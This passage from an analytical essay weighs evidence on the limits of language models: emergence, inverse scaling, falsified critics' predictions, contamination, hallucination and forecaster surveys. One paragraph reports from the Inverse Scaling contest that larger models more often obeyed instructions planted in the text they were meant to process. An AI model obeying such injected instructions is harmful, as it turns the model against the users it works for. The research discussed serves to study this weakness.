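The comparisons so far have mostly concerned average error, which tends to fall smoothly, but critics of a paradigm usually point to something its systems cannot do at all. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. The paper concludes that extrapolating the performance of smaller models is not enough to predict such abilities. If so, a small model's complete failure at a task is very weak evidence that larger ones will fail.

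In 2023 Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied that many of these jumps come from how researchers score the answers. Suppose a sum has a ten-digit answer and a model earns a mark only if every digit is right. If the digits are independent, its chance of a mark is its chance of getting one digit right, raised to the tenth power.

| Chance of getting each digit right | Chance of getting the whole answer right |
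|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 70% | 3% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

The model could improve steadily from 50% to 70% on single digits while its score on whole answers stayed close to zero. A researcher who looked only at whole answers would see no progress and then a sudden leap.

The text-selection experiments give this argument some practical support. On two programming tests, Magnusson and colleagues' small models scored too low to show which text collection was better. When the researchers instead measured the probability each model assigned to the correct answer, the small models' results identified the better collection about 80% of the time. The same change did not help on two mathematics tests, so a smoother measure doesn't always reveal hidden progress.

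Some jumps in ability also remain when a different measure is used. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes a retrieval task that a transformer can solve at a given difficulty only if it has a minimum number of layers. This is a clear counterexample to the claim that emergence is always an illusion, though it is a single, artificial task. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of the debate, mentions another kind of jump. Models that differ only in their random starting weights can fall into two groups, one that acquires an ability and one that does not. The average over many models then rises gradually even though each model jumps.

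The two sides disagree more about forecasting than about ceilings. On either view, a small model's score of zero doesn't show how a larger model will do. Schaeffer and his colleagues offer a way to learn more from the small model by checking whether it is getting closer to the right answer.

### Tasks on which larger models did worse

A score that falls as models grow looks like stronger evidence of a limit than a score of zero. In 2022, the organizers of a contest called the Inverse Scaling Prize asked for tasks on which larger language models did worse, and they selected eleven.

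One of these tasks added the word "not" to ordinary multiple-choice questions. A small model that cannot answer the original questions performs at chance, so with two options it gets half right. A better model can answer the original questions but does not account for the "not", so it picks the wrong option nearly every time. A model that also accounts for the "not" gets most answers right. The score therefore falls and then rises as the models become more capable.

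*Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (2022) reports that on six of eleven tasks, scores fell as models grew but rose again once the models were large enough. With a single worked example in the prompt, scores on all eleven tasks either turned upward at larger sizes or stayed flat. When the models also wrote out intermediate steps, scores on many of the tasks improved steadily with size. A decline over several model sizes was therefore a poor predictor of scores at larger sizes.

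However, performance on five of the eleven tasks did not turn upward without help, and some of these failures may have deeper causes. *Inverse Scaling* (2023), the paper on the contest, singles out prompt injection, in which the text a model is supposed to process contains instructions of its own. Performance first improved with size and then declined, because larger models became more likely to obey the planted instructions. The paper predicted that this weakness would probably keep growing with scale. The explanation is plausible, since developers also want better models to follow instructions. But the weakness then lies in what the models learn to do, which a change in training might fix, so the trend alone cannot establish a ceiling.

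### Predicting scores on particular tasks

Researchers often predict a model's task score in two steps. They first use a scaling law to predict the model's loss, its average error in predicting text, and then fit an S-shaped curve that converts the loss into a score. The curve starts near the score from random guessing, rises as the loss falls, and levels off near the maximum score.

Loss can be a poor predictor of task performance when the design changes. In Tay and colleagues' experiments, the large lightweight-convolution model and the base transformer had almost the same loss, 1.76 and 1.75, after training on the same text. After further training on a reading test called SQuAD, the convolution model scored 76 and the transformer scored 86. As ALBERT, a transformer that reuses the same weights in every layer, grew from small to large, its loss improved from 2.36 to 2.20, but its SQuAD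 score dropped from 77 to 27. Tay and colleagues suspected that their version of ALBERT shared too many weights.

Other evidence is more encouraging. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) rely on a 2025 finding that models trained on the same text have similar abilities when their losses are equal, even if their designs differ. They found that this rule held for two kinds of transformer but not for lightweight convolution, so it seems safest for closely related designs.

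Even within one design, performance on many tasks is hard to predict. Lourie and colleagues cite an earlier estimate that as few as 39% of tasks scale reliably. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) replaces the S-shaped curve with a network trained to forecast a model's scores from its earlier scores and its losses on individual tokens. Across 66 tasks, the network's forecasts were off by an average of 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for the S-shaped curves, and it also worked for model families it had not been trained on. But a low average error can still include a few large misses, and sudden jumps and reversals matter most for judging ceilings.

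### Tuning and the limits of extrapolation

All these comparisons assume that each small model was trained with well-chosen settings, such as the learning rate. Lourie and colleagues tested how much this matters by training small transformers with many random combinations of settings. With four combinations per size, they could see no scaling law. With 64, the law was visible but imprecise, and with 256 it was accurate.

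Small models were also the hardest to tune. At 4 million weights, 7.9% of the random combinations of settings came close to the best result, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. A researcher who tries only a few settings on a small model may therefore get a result that depends more on luck with the settings than on the quality of the method. The connectionists of the 1960s and 1980s worked with far smaller networks and could do few runs, so some of their disappointing results may have come from poorly chosen settings.

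Poor small-scale evidence has misled large projects too. Kaplan and colleagues concluded in 2020 that developers with more compute should increase model size much faster than the amount of training text. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues found that both should grow at the same rate. By then, developers had built several very large models trained on too little text for their size. Later researchers traced the disagreement to choices that mainly affect small models, such as how to count the weights and whether to retune the training settings at each size.

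Small models take little enough compute to tune carefully. Lourie and colleagues estimate that one training run with a billion weights takes as much compute as 65,536 runs with 4 million. They fitted a scaling law to models of 4 to 34 million weights, and it gave good predictions for models up to about eight times larger but became unreliable beyond that. When they repeated the fit with separate samples of 128 runs, the curves agreed closely near the data but gave very different values for the irreducible error.

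The problem of crossing curves arose in a comparison of two versions of the transformer, one with layer normalisation before each main operation and one with it after. Normalising before worked better at the sizes tested. If each version has its own irreducible error, the fitted curves eventually cross and normalising after works better, but if both have the same irreducible error, normalising before stays ahead. The measurements were not enough to determine which assumption was right.

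Lourie and colleagues recommended putting normalisation first, because that version performed better where they had data and was easier to tune. The field had already made the same choice after about three years of debate. They knew this when they made their recommendation, so the agreement is only modest support for their method.

A small experiment is most informative when researchers train models of several well-separated sizes, tune each one thoroughly, use a score that is not stuck near zero, and forecast no more than about a tenfold increase in size. It also helps if they can explain why one design does better, as with the LSTM's limited memory. Such an experiment can be a good basis for deciding what to build next, but a much poorer one for estimating a ceiling, because the irreducible error has almost no visible effect until the curve begins to flatten.

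## Later scores of claims that language models cannot do a task

Critics of language models have often picked a task that the latest system failed and given a reason why every system of its kind would fail too, but they have seldom argued from scaling curves. Several of their claims about tasks were specific enough to check against later results.

### The Winograd schemas

In the sentence "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too big", "it" means the trophy, but if "big" is replaced with "small", "it" means the suitcase. Such pairs of sentences are called Winograd schemas, after an example by Terry Winograd. In *The Winograd Schema Challenge*, Levesque, Davis and Morgenstern (2012) proposed them as a replacement for the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation. A program gets one sentence from each pair, chosen at random, so a shortcut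 such as picking the nearest noun works only half the time.

Levesque and his colleagues reasoned much as Bar-Hillel had about the box in the pen. A reader has to know how sizes affect whether one thing fits inside another, and the sentence doesn't include that information. They called the test "Google-proof" because they thought access to huge amounts of text would probably not help much. In another schema, town councillors refused demonstrators a permit because "they" feared violence, or because "they" advocated it. The three thought it "wildly implausible" that statistical properties of those words could reveal who "they" were.

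At first the results supported them. The best entry in a 2016 contest scored 58%, according to the contest's web page, *The Winograd Schema Challenge*, and nobody won a prize. *Generalised Winograd Schema and its Contextuality* (2023) reports that a system scored 57.1% on the original schemas in 2018. Language models trained on large amounts of text then reached 72.5% in May 2019 and 90.1% that November, which is about as well as people do.

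In *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge*, Kocijan, Davis and colleagues (2022) conceded that the test had been beaten but denied that the systems that beat it had common sense. Davis and Morgenstern had helped to design the test, and Gary Marcus was also a co-author. They argued that a model given extra training on pronoun problems might be unable to use the same knowledge for anything else. They also acknowledged that some people had predicted this outcome. Douglas Hofstadter had warned Davis in 2011 that the challenge would lead to clever techniques for one narrow problem but no understanding. Ed Hovy had said that a smart graduate student could probably solve it, and Vid Kocijan was a graduate student when he built the system that scored 72.5%.

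Their position is coherent, because if common sense is enough to pass the test but isn't the only way to pass, then only a failure is informative. But the original argument was that nothing except background knowledge could explain a pass. Like Bar-Hillel, the designers had wrongly assumed that no methods existed beyond those they could think of.

### The GPT-2 and GPT-3 failure lists

Marcus made a broader case in January 2020. In *GPT-2 and the Nature of Intelligence*, published in The Gradient, he gave the openings of sentences to GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion weights, which often completed them absurdly. In June 2022 the blogger Scott Alexander tried nine of the openings GPT-2 had failed on with an updated GPT-3, a much larger model, and published the results in *My Bet* on Astral Codex Ten.

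| Opening, in brief | GPT-2 | Updated GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Two trophies on a table, then another | five trophies | three |
| One cookie on each of four plates | 24 cookies | 4 |
| Grew up in Mykonos, speaks fluent... | Creole | Greek |
| Grew up in Hamburg, speaks fluent... | English | German |
| Left keys in a pub and went home | keys are on an old genie in England | keys are in my purse |
| A bottle breaks and all the water comes out | a few drops of beer remain | a third of a litre remains |

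Alexander counted five to seven of the nine as correct, depending on how strict he was. Marcus had explained GPT-2's errors by saying that predicting the next word is different from working out what has happened, and that tracking objects and events lay outside its scope. He concluded that it was time to "consider investing in different approaches". The updated GPT-3 was still a network trained to predict text, though it had also been trained on human feedback.

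Marcus and Davis had drawn up a second list when GPT-3 appeared in 2020. OpenAI did not give them access, so a colleague ran their tests. In *GPT-3, Bloviator*, they reported problems in every kind of reasoning they tried. For example, GPT-3 added "You are now dead" to a story in which someone adds a little grape juice to a glass of cranberry juice and drinks it.

Marcus and Davis published the full record of 157 tests as *Experiments testing GPT-3's ability at commonsense reasoning*. It lists 71 successes, 70 failures and 16 flawed answers. They called these totals "essentially meaningless" because they had written the prompts to be difficult and had dropped any that a game running on GPT-3 answered sensibly. Such a list can show that failures exist but not how common they are.

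Alexander retested six of the failures and gave the updated model 4.5 out of 6. Marcus replied in *What does it mean when an AI fails?* with Davis's objection that retesting only the failures can't detect backsliding. Chance can also turn a failure into a success, because GPT-3 usually picked its words partly at random. If an unchanged model had a 45% chance of success on every prompt, which was its success rate on the whole list, it would get an average of 2.7 of six old failures right on a second attempt. When Davis reran the full set, he found fewer absurd answers and some corrections, but also some new mistakes.

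Marcus accepted that the examples were improving but denied that the general problems were getting better. He offered to bet that he and Davis would find lots of reasoning failures in GPT-4 within a day of getting access. After GPT-4 came out in March 2023, xcorr's *Does GPT-4 have common sense?* (2023) found that it was still fairly easy to make the model say outrageous things about everyday objects, for instance about eating soup without a spoon.

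Marcus was right that failures would continue, but this was a very safe prediction. Any imperfect system will produce lots of failures for someone who looks hard enough, and his bet set no limit on his attempts. Alexander made a related point in Astral Codex Ten's *Somewhat Contra Marcus On AI Scaling* by putting the same questions to a five-year-old. In *Will future deep learning models with more parameters*, Pinker doubted that each new GPT would avoid its predecessor's blunders, and added that avoiding them would not show progress toward general intelligence. That may be true, but it means correcting the blunders could never count against his view.

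Marcus has also complained, in *Does AI really need a paradigm shift?*, that Alexander has him saying GPT's failures "prove" statistical AI is a dead end. He did not go that far in his 2020 article, where he treated the failures as a reason to spend money elsewhere. That is a claim about statistical AI's prospects more than about its ceiling.

### An object on a moved table

Yann LeCun argued in a January 2022 podcast interview that a model trained only on text, however powerful, would never learn that pushing a table also moves an object sitting on it. His reason was that this is too obvious for anyone to write down.

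By 2023 ChatGPT users were getting the right answer. Nobody seems to have run a controlled test at the time, but current models easily answer the question and variations with trays, carts and boats. LeCun was probably right that few texts state the principle, but many imply it. In stories, waiters carry glasses on trays and passengers arrive where their ship does, and a model predicts such passages better if it has learned the principle.

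LeCun's wider argument, that text is a narrow source of experience, doesn't depend on the table example. In a later interview, Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*, he estimated that a four-year-old has taken in about 10¹⁵ bytes through the optic nerve. The text used to train a language model is about 2 × 10¹³ bytes, a fiftieth as much, though a person would need 170,000 years to read it. The argument is reasonable, but raw bytes are a crude measure of what there is to learn, because one moment's view is nearly identical to the next, and people who are blind from birth also know what happens when a table moves.

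### The bet on image composition

In June 2022 OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2 could draw an astronaut, a fox and lipstick, but it tended to put the lipstick on the astronaut. Alexander guessed that a slightly better language model would fix most such errors. A reader called Vitor thought they went to the heart of what these systems lacked, and that truly solving the problem might require solving AI as a whole. They bet $100 on five prompts:

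- a stained-glass library scene in which a raven sits on a woman's shoulder and carries a key in its beak
- an oil painting, set in a factory, of a man watching a cat that wears a top hat
- a digital picture of a desert, crossed by a child on a llama whose tail has a bell on it
- a 3D image of a fox in lipstick, held by an astronaut in space
- a pixel-art cathedral in which a farmer holds a red basketball

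A model would get ten attempts at each prompt. Alexander would win if, by June 2025, at least one of the ten was right in every detail for at least three prompts.

| Date | Model | Prompts passed | Who judged |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | DALL-E 2 | 0 | Alexander |
| September 2022 | Imagen | 3 | Alexander |
| September 2022 | Imagen (same images) | 1 | Surge AI |
| January 2024 | DALL-E 3 | 2 | Surge AI |
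| December 2024 | Imagen 3 | 3 | Alexander |
| June 2025 | GPT-4o | 5 | Alexander and the agreed judge |

Alexander declared victory in Astral Codex Ten's *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months*. Readers objected, and Surge AI, a company that employs people to rate AI output, ruled against him, partly because the llama had no proper bell on its tail and the basketball was too orange. In the 2024 check, its raters accepted nine of DALL-E 3's ten cats and two of its ten farmers, but none of its llamas, ravens or foxes. They rejected all 50 images from a rival system, Midjourney. Forecasters had given Alexander a 62% chance of winning by then, so the optimists also expected success too soon.

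Astral Codex Ten's *Now I Really Won That AI Bet* (2025) reports that GPT-4o passed all five prompts at the first attempt, a better result than the terms required. The terms allowed ten attempts per prompt, which would give a model that draws a scene correctly only 7% of the time an even chance of passing that prompt.

The bet doesn't show that size alone fixed the problem. According to OpenAI, DALL-E was a diffusion model, which gradually refines random noise into a picture, whereas GPT-4o produces images piece by piece inside the language model. This fits Alexander's guess about better language models, but not his further prediction that a bigger but otherwise similar DALL-E would be enough.

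In *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap*, Marcus agreed that Alexander had won but denied that GPT-4o had mastered composition. He argued that developers can train on any published prompt, so success on five famous ones is little evidence of success on new ones. GPT-4o failed four times in a row when he asked it to draw a stage with five characters, among them a one-armed person, a five-legged dog and a three-headed bear. He predicted that such failures would still be easy to find at the end of 2027. Alexander had also found a failure when he asked for a fox with lipstick, a basketball, a newspaper and a raven all at once.

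*Rerunning experiments on text to image generation with unusual object/body part specifications* (Davis, 2025) repeated 17 requests that Davis had put to ChatGPT in November 2024, including those it had got right. ChatGPT had three attempts at each, with corrections in between. It had failed 11 of the 17 in November, but in July 2025 it failed only four of those, plus one new request. It could now draw a rabbit with four ears and a violin without a bridge. But when Davis asked for an aeroplane with eagle's wings instead of ordinary ones, it drew both kinds, and it never drew a bicycle with both pedals in a workable position.

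Davis called this a very substantial improvement with room for more, which seems right. His requests were already public, several since 2022, so publishing a failure evidently doesn't guarantee that the next model will learn the answer.

### ARC-AGI

Marcus also cited poor scores on ARC-AGI-2 as evidence that composition was unsolved. François Chollet, then at Google, had designed the original ARC in 2019 so that a system could not get a high score through practice. He defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given its prior knowledge and experience. By that definition, a program's skill at chess is weak evidence of intelligence, because the program can play millions of practice games. Each ARC puzzle has its own rule. The solver studies a few coloured grids before and after a change, such as filling in every enclosed shape, and applies the same change to a new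 grid.

In 2024 Chollet argued that language models mostly retrieve and reapply patterns they have memorised, so making them larger would not let them handle real novelty. GPT-4o scored about 5% on his ARC benchmark. That December OpenAI's o3, which had learned to produce long chains of thought, scored 75.7%, and 87.5% with 172 times as much compute. OpenAI had trained o3 on part of ARC's public practice set. Chollet called the result a breakthrough. He maintained that giving GPT-4 more compute could not have produced it, so he credited the gain to a new method.

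Chollet's team released harder versions, which lasted less long:

| Test | Score soon after release | Later scores |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2 | 3.0% (May 2025) | 92.5% (July 2026) |
| ARC-AGI-3, Standard harness | 0.50% (March 2026) | 62.7% (September 2026) |

ARC-AGI-3 consists of small games with no instructions, so the player has to work out the controls and the goal. People can solve all of them. A model plays through a harness, the software that shows it the game, stores its notes and carries out its moves. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the tests, reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026) that the model scored 62.7% on one harness and 99.9% on another, which had features OpenAI had designed for managing the model's context. The foundation uses the lower score for comparison with other models. The 37-point gap shows how much a score can depend on the harness.

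The low early scores were worthless within about a year as forecasts of what neural networks would fail to do. Chollet's explanation for the low scores has held up better. The gains came after new training methods as well as more compute, and developers can generate endless practice puzzles in a known format, which is what he wanted to rule out. The ARC Prize Foundation says it does not claim that Astra has general intelligence.

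### Apple's puzzle study

In *The Illusion of Thinking* (June 2025), a group at Apple led by Parshin Shojaee and Iman Mirzadeh tested models that write out their reasoning, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1. The group used puzzles whose difficulty it could raise one step at a time. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of discs between three pegs, one disc at a time, without ever putting a larger disc on a smaller one. The models did well with a few discs, but beyond a certain number they almost never solved the puzzle. Near that point they began to write less reasoning, although they were allowed to write more. Giving them the algorithm hardly helped. The group concluded that the models had a fundamental limit in scaling up their reasoning.

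Alex Lawsen, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, replied within days that the models had reached their output limit because they had to list every move. He had meant his paper partly as a joke, and parts of its mathematics were wrong, but readers can check his objection. Solving the puzzle with n discs takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves. Each move takes about ten tokens to write, and the limit was 64,000 tokens.

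| Discs | Moves | Tokens needed | Chance of no slip at 99.9% accuracy per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 127 | 1,270 | 88% |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | 36% |
| 15 | 32,767 | 327,670 | practically zero |

The limit explains the failures at 15 discs but not those at eight to ten, where the full list would easily have fitted. Some failures in these smaller cases could come from rare slips that add up, as the last column shows, without any sudden loss of ability.

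Lawsen's other objection was more damaging. The Apple group had counted failures on river-crossing puzzles that are impossible to solve, those with six or more pairs of people and a boat that holds three. A month later, a Spanish group led by Iñaki Dellibarda Varela repeated the study using only solvable versions, and the models handled crossings with more than 100 pairs. But they still had trouble with the Tower of Hanoi at around eight discs, even when they could work in stages.

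In November 2025 Elliot Meyerson and colleagues used a small language model to solve a 20-disc Tower of Hanoi, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without an error. They asked the model for only one move at a time. Several copies answered each request, and the system accepted a move once it led the vote by enough. The result shows that the collapse came from how people were using the models, and that error-checking software can prevent it. The researchers had to supply the strategy, though, so a model may still be unable to plan such a solution alone.

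### Contamination and practice for known tests

Contamination, which occurs when a model's training data contains test questions or close copies of them, could also explain all these later improvements. The Winograd schemas had been on the web since about 2011. Kocijan and colleagues note that six sentences in a popular training set reappear in the test almost unchanged.

Two checks suggest that leaked answers explain only a small part of the high scores. In June 2019 a system scored 89.0% on a version of the test whose final questions came from an unreleased collection. When OpenAI searched GPT-3's training text in 2020, it flagged 45% of the schemas as possibly contaminated, but accuracy on the rest was only 2.6% lower. GPT-3 got about 88% right with no special training on pronouns, which also weakens the argument that only models fine-tuned for the task could pass. Davis had evidently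 come to expect this, since he says in *Some more GPT-3 Experiments* that he was confident GPT-3 would do well on the schemas.

A developer can also fix published failures one by one. *Is Open AI cooking the books on GPT 3* (2022) raised this suspicion after GPT-3, which had once answered a question about a meaningless correlation with nonsense, began giving the same sensible answer every time. Alexander checked for this by pairing each of Marcus's prompts with a similar one of his own, and found no sign that OpenAI had fixed the answers to Marcus's exact prompts. But this check can't detect training on a whole type of question.

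Such training is common and often legitimate, just as it is for pupils to practise on old exam papers. The system that scored 90.1% on the Winograd schemas was first trained on about 40,000 similar problems written by paid workers. But after such training, the test no longer measures how a system handles unfamiliar problems.

Testing models on new questions of the same type is the best way to measure how much contamination has inflated their scores. In 2024 Hugh Zhang and colleagues at Scale AI wrote more than a thousand arithmetic word problems to match a widely used set. Some models scored several percentage points lower on the new problems, while the leading ones did about as well as on the originals. Contamination had therefore inflated some scores, but it did not account for the overall progress.

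### Which claims get a score

All these claims were unusually easy to score, because it is easy to check whether a model has interpreted a pronoun correctly or drawn a llama with a bell on its tail. Developers can also work toward a clear target, so shortfalls that are easy to measure may disappear sooner than others. Marcus's claim that the models lack a genuine causal model of the world has no agreed test, and none of these episodes has refuted it.

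People are also more likely to remember a claim that language models will never do something if it turns out to be wrong. LeCun's table example is famous because he was wrong about it. Nobody has a complete list of what critics said language models could not do, so it would be a mistake to calculate the critics' success rate from the well-known cases. A fairer test of Marcus's forecast for 2027 would have neutral people write several hundred prompts in advance, keep them private and report how many a model gets wrong, which would be more useful than another single example of a failure.

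### Shortfalls that persist

Some of the most important failures can't be settled by a single example, because they are matters of how often something happens.

Language models still make up answers. Adam Kalai and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, argued in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that ordinary scoring encourages it. If a right answer earns one point and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn nothing, a guess with a 10% chance of being right is always worth making. If a wrong answer costs a point, the same guess loses 0.8 points on average. OpenAI's own comparison of two models on short factual questions shows the effect:

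| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined to answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |
| GPT-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |

The newer model gave no more correct answers, but it made about a third as many false statements. Kalai and colleagues also proved that a model trained only to predict text must make errors on arbitrary facts that appear just once in its training data, such as an obscure person's birthday. They don't regard this as a ceiling, because a model can learn to decline to answer. Checking answers also helps, but most everyday questions have no equivalent of the proof checker Lean. In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, many with proofs in Lean, and warned that the results without formal proofs could contain errors, as The Next Web reported in *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released*.

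Reliability on long tasks is improving quickly from a low base. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures a task's length by how long it takes a skilled human. It then estimates a model's 50% horizon, the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. This was 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 and about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. Few employers would accept a 50% success rate, however. The philosopher Toby Ord suggested in 2025 that a model's chance of failing may be roughly constant for each minute of a task. If so, a model with a 50% horizon of 12 hours would have an 80% horizon of just under four hours and a 99% horizon of about ten minutes. Actual 80% horizons can be shorter than Ord's rule implies. METR originally estimated a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, which would imply an 80% horizon of 93 minutes. Its estimate of the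 80% horizon was 27 minutes.

Results from actual work are consistent with this. More than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's research agents completed successfully still needed human intervention, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (September 2026). In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents the questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Two cases are a very small sample, but they test open-ended research, which a puzzle with a known answer does not.

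Language models still learn extremely inefficiently from text. By about the age of 13, a child may have heard 100 million words. Alibaba trained its Qwen3 models, released in 2025, on 36 trillion tokens, which is probably over 200,000 times as much. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the models, which learn many languages and far more facts than any child, and get none of the sights and sounds that LeCun counted. They can also pick up some new tasks from a handful of examples in a prompt, as they did on SCAN. But they do not normally retain what they learn that way once the prompt is gone, unless a developer retrains them or gives them an external store of notes.

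## What researchers and forecasters expected

People who work with a method every day may know more about its prospects than its test results show, so their expectations could help predict a paradigm's ceiling. But nearly all the forecasts that anyone can check are about speed (when someone will reach a standard) rather than a ceiling (whether a paradigm can ever reach it).

### Early optimism

In a November 1957 lecture, Herbert Simon predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion, discover and prove an important new theorem, and write music that critics admired. He also expected most psychological theories to take the form of computer programs. The Logic Theorist had produced its first proofs only about a year earlier, so he was extrapolating from an early success, as others did from early failures.

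Two of Simon's predictions came true about thirty years late. In 1996, a theorem prover written by William McCune settled the Robbins problem, an algebra question open since the 1930s, and in 1997 Deep Blue beat Kasparov at chess. Both programs relied on symbolic search, so Simon was right about what symbolic AI could eventually do in chess and, arguably, in mathematics, but it took four times as long as he predicted. Dreyfus was more accurate than Simon about the next ten years of computer chess, but less accurate about how good it would eventually become.

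In 1965 Herbert Simon wrote that within twenty years machines could do any work a man can do. In 1985 the best expert systems still failed on problems just outside their narrow subjects, and nothing since then suggests that symbolic AI alone would have reached that level with more time.

Press claims for the perceptron were even bolder but mostly had no dates. In 1958 the *New York Times* described a machine that would one day walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself and "be conscious of its existence", according to Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*. Neural networks can now do the first four, at least when connected to a robot. But in the demonstration behind the article, a simulated perceptron had only learned to tell cards marked on the left from cards marked on the right. That result was no basis for the predictions, so the ones that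 came true are not evidence of good judgement.

### Ninety-five dated predictions

In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) looked for patterns in 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, 95 of which gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of these to a single year, for example by taking the midpoint of a range. The dates often differed by fifty years or more, and about a third were 16 to 25 years after the prediction was made. Fifteen predictions had already failed, and their dates had been set about as far ahead as those of the rest.

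A predicted date about twenty years away is convenient because it makes the work sound relevant but is unlikely to embarrass the forecaster during their career. Armstrong and Sotala also rejected the popular idea that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from death, because only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the predictor's expected death.

The paper's best-known finding, that experts and non-experts made indistinguishable predictions, was a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, explains that the two had apparently misread a spreadsheet column. It recorded how someone had arrived at a date, not whether that person was an expert, so the futurist Ray Kurzweil and several others appeared in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala agreed, and Armstrong sorted the predictions again:

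| Who made the prediction | Share 10 to 25 years ahead | Share 75 years or more ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers working on general AI | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |

The groups are small, but people who had chosen to work on general intelligence seem to have been more optimistic than other AI researchers. This doesn't show who was more accurate, since most of the dates they predicted had not yet arrived.

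People who publish predictions may also be unusually optimistic, so the field as a whole may have been more cautious than its famous quotations suggest. AI Impacts' *Guide to pages on AI timeline predictions* lists a survey from the 1970s in which 67 AI and computer science researchers were "not especially optimistic". Most apparently expected human-level AI to take more than forty years.

Armstrong and Sotala also explained the poor forecasts without relying on the spreadsheet. Experts tend to judge well when they face similar problems repeatedly and quickly learn whether they were right, but nobody forecasting human-level AI gets that kind of feedback. Armstrong and Sotala also distinguished "grind", or progress through more work and money, from insight. People can estimate roughly how long grind will take, but not when someone will have a new idea. This suggests that experts can forecast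 progress fairly well when a method lacks only compute or data, and much less well when the method itself is missing. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2014) later examined five predictions and found that experts were generally overconfident.

### Surveys about the limits of scaling

A forecaster's date for human-level AI doesn't show which paradigm they expect to produce it. *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) asked more directly about limits. It surveyed researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the field that builds programs to handle human language, in May and June 2022, about six months before ChatGPT appeared. The published results cover 327 people who had each co-authored at least two papers at the field's main venues in the previous three years, about 5% of everyone who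 qualified.

Only 17% of respondents agreed that, given any amount of compute and data that could exist this century, scaling up "established existing techniques" would be enough to practically solve any important real-world problem in NLP. Respondents had guessed, on average, that 47% would agree, the largest gap between guess and result in the survey. Half thought that explicit linguistic structure, such as syntax, would be necessary to solve some important problems, and 51% thought the same about strong assumptions designed by experts, such as symbolic systems.

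The statement about scaling covers the whole century, so nobody can judge yet whether it is right. The claim that explicit linguistic structure is necessary has become harder to defend, because language models now translate, summarise and answer questions without a built-in grammar. But to agree with it, respondents had to believe only that *some* important problems would need such structure. The sample was also biased. Americans made up 58% of respondents but 35% of the members of the field's main association, and 37% of respondents had found the survey through Twitter.

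In a survey for the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence's report on the future of AI research (AAAI, 2025), 76% of respondents thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to produce artificial general intelligence (AGI) (quoted in O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026, *What are AI researchers worried about?*). AGI usually means a system that matches people at most intellectual tasks. The survey had 475 respondents, about 20% of them students. Two-thirds worked mainly in universities and 19% in corporate research. Respondents could choose which topics to answer questions on, and only about 55% chose reasoning, so probably fewer than 475 people answered the AGI question.

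In the survey's section on reasoning, 61.8% of respondents estimated that symbolic techniques would have to make up at least half of a system with human-level reasoning. That estimate is closer to a judgement about the ceiling of neural networks, and early evidence is against it. In July 2025, four months after the report came out, language models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad with proofs written in ordinary language. However, competition mathematics is only one kind of reasoning, and respondents may have had more everyday kinds in mind.

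Both surveys asked whether scaling existing techniques would be enough. A paradigm's ceiling includes what it could achieve with any refinement that keeps its basic idea, so these results don't show that most researchers think neural networks have a low ceiling. Someone who thought neural networks would succeed with a better training method would have counted as a sceptic about scaling. It's also unclear what respondents took "current AI approaches" to cover, including whether they counted the training methods that had just produced o3.

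O'Donovan and colleagues ran a much larger survey of 4,260 AI researchers, asking mainly about risks and benefits. They collected the answers in mid-2024 and published the results in March 2026. They object to using researchers as forecasters because a single probability hides how uncertain and divided a field is. They also cite evidence from other technologies that the people closest to the work are often less certain than those one step away. This is a good reason to report the spread of answers as well as the average, but funders still have to act on somebody's expectations.

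A panel run by the Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies forecasting, more recently answered a different question. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, which covers April and May 2026, defines AGI as a system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, for no more than five times the cost. The median expert saw an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree, before 2100, that such a system existed. Assuming this would happen, the median date was 2050. A forecaster who held both views would put the chance of AGI by 2050 at about 40%.

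These answers are compatible with the AAAI result. A researcher can doubt that scaling will be enough and still expect AGI by 2050, because 24 years leave time for new methods.

### Forecasts with a score

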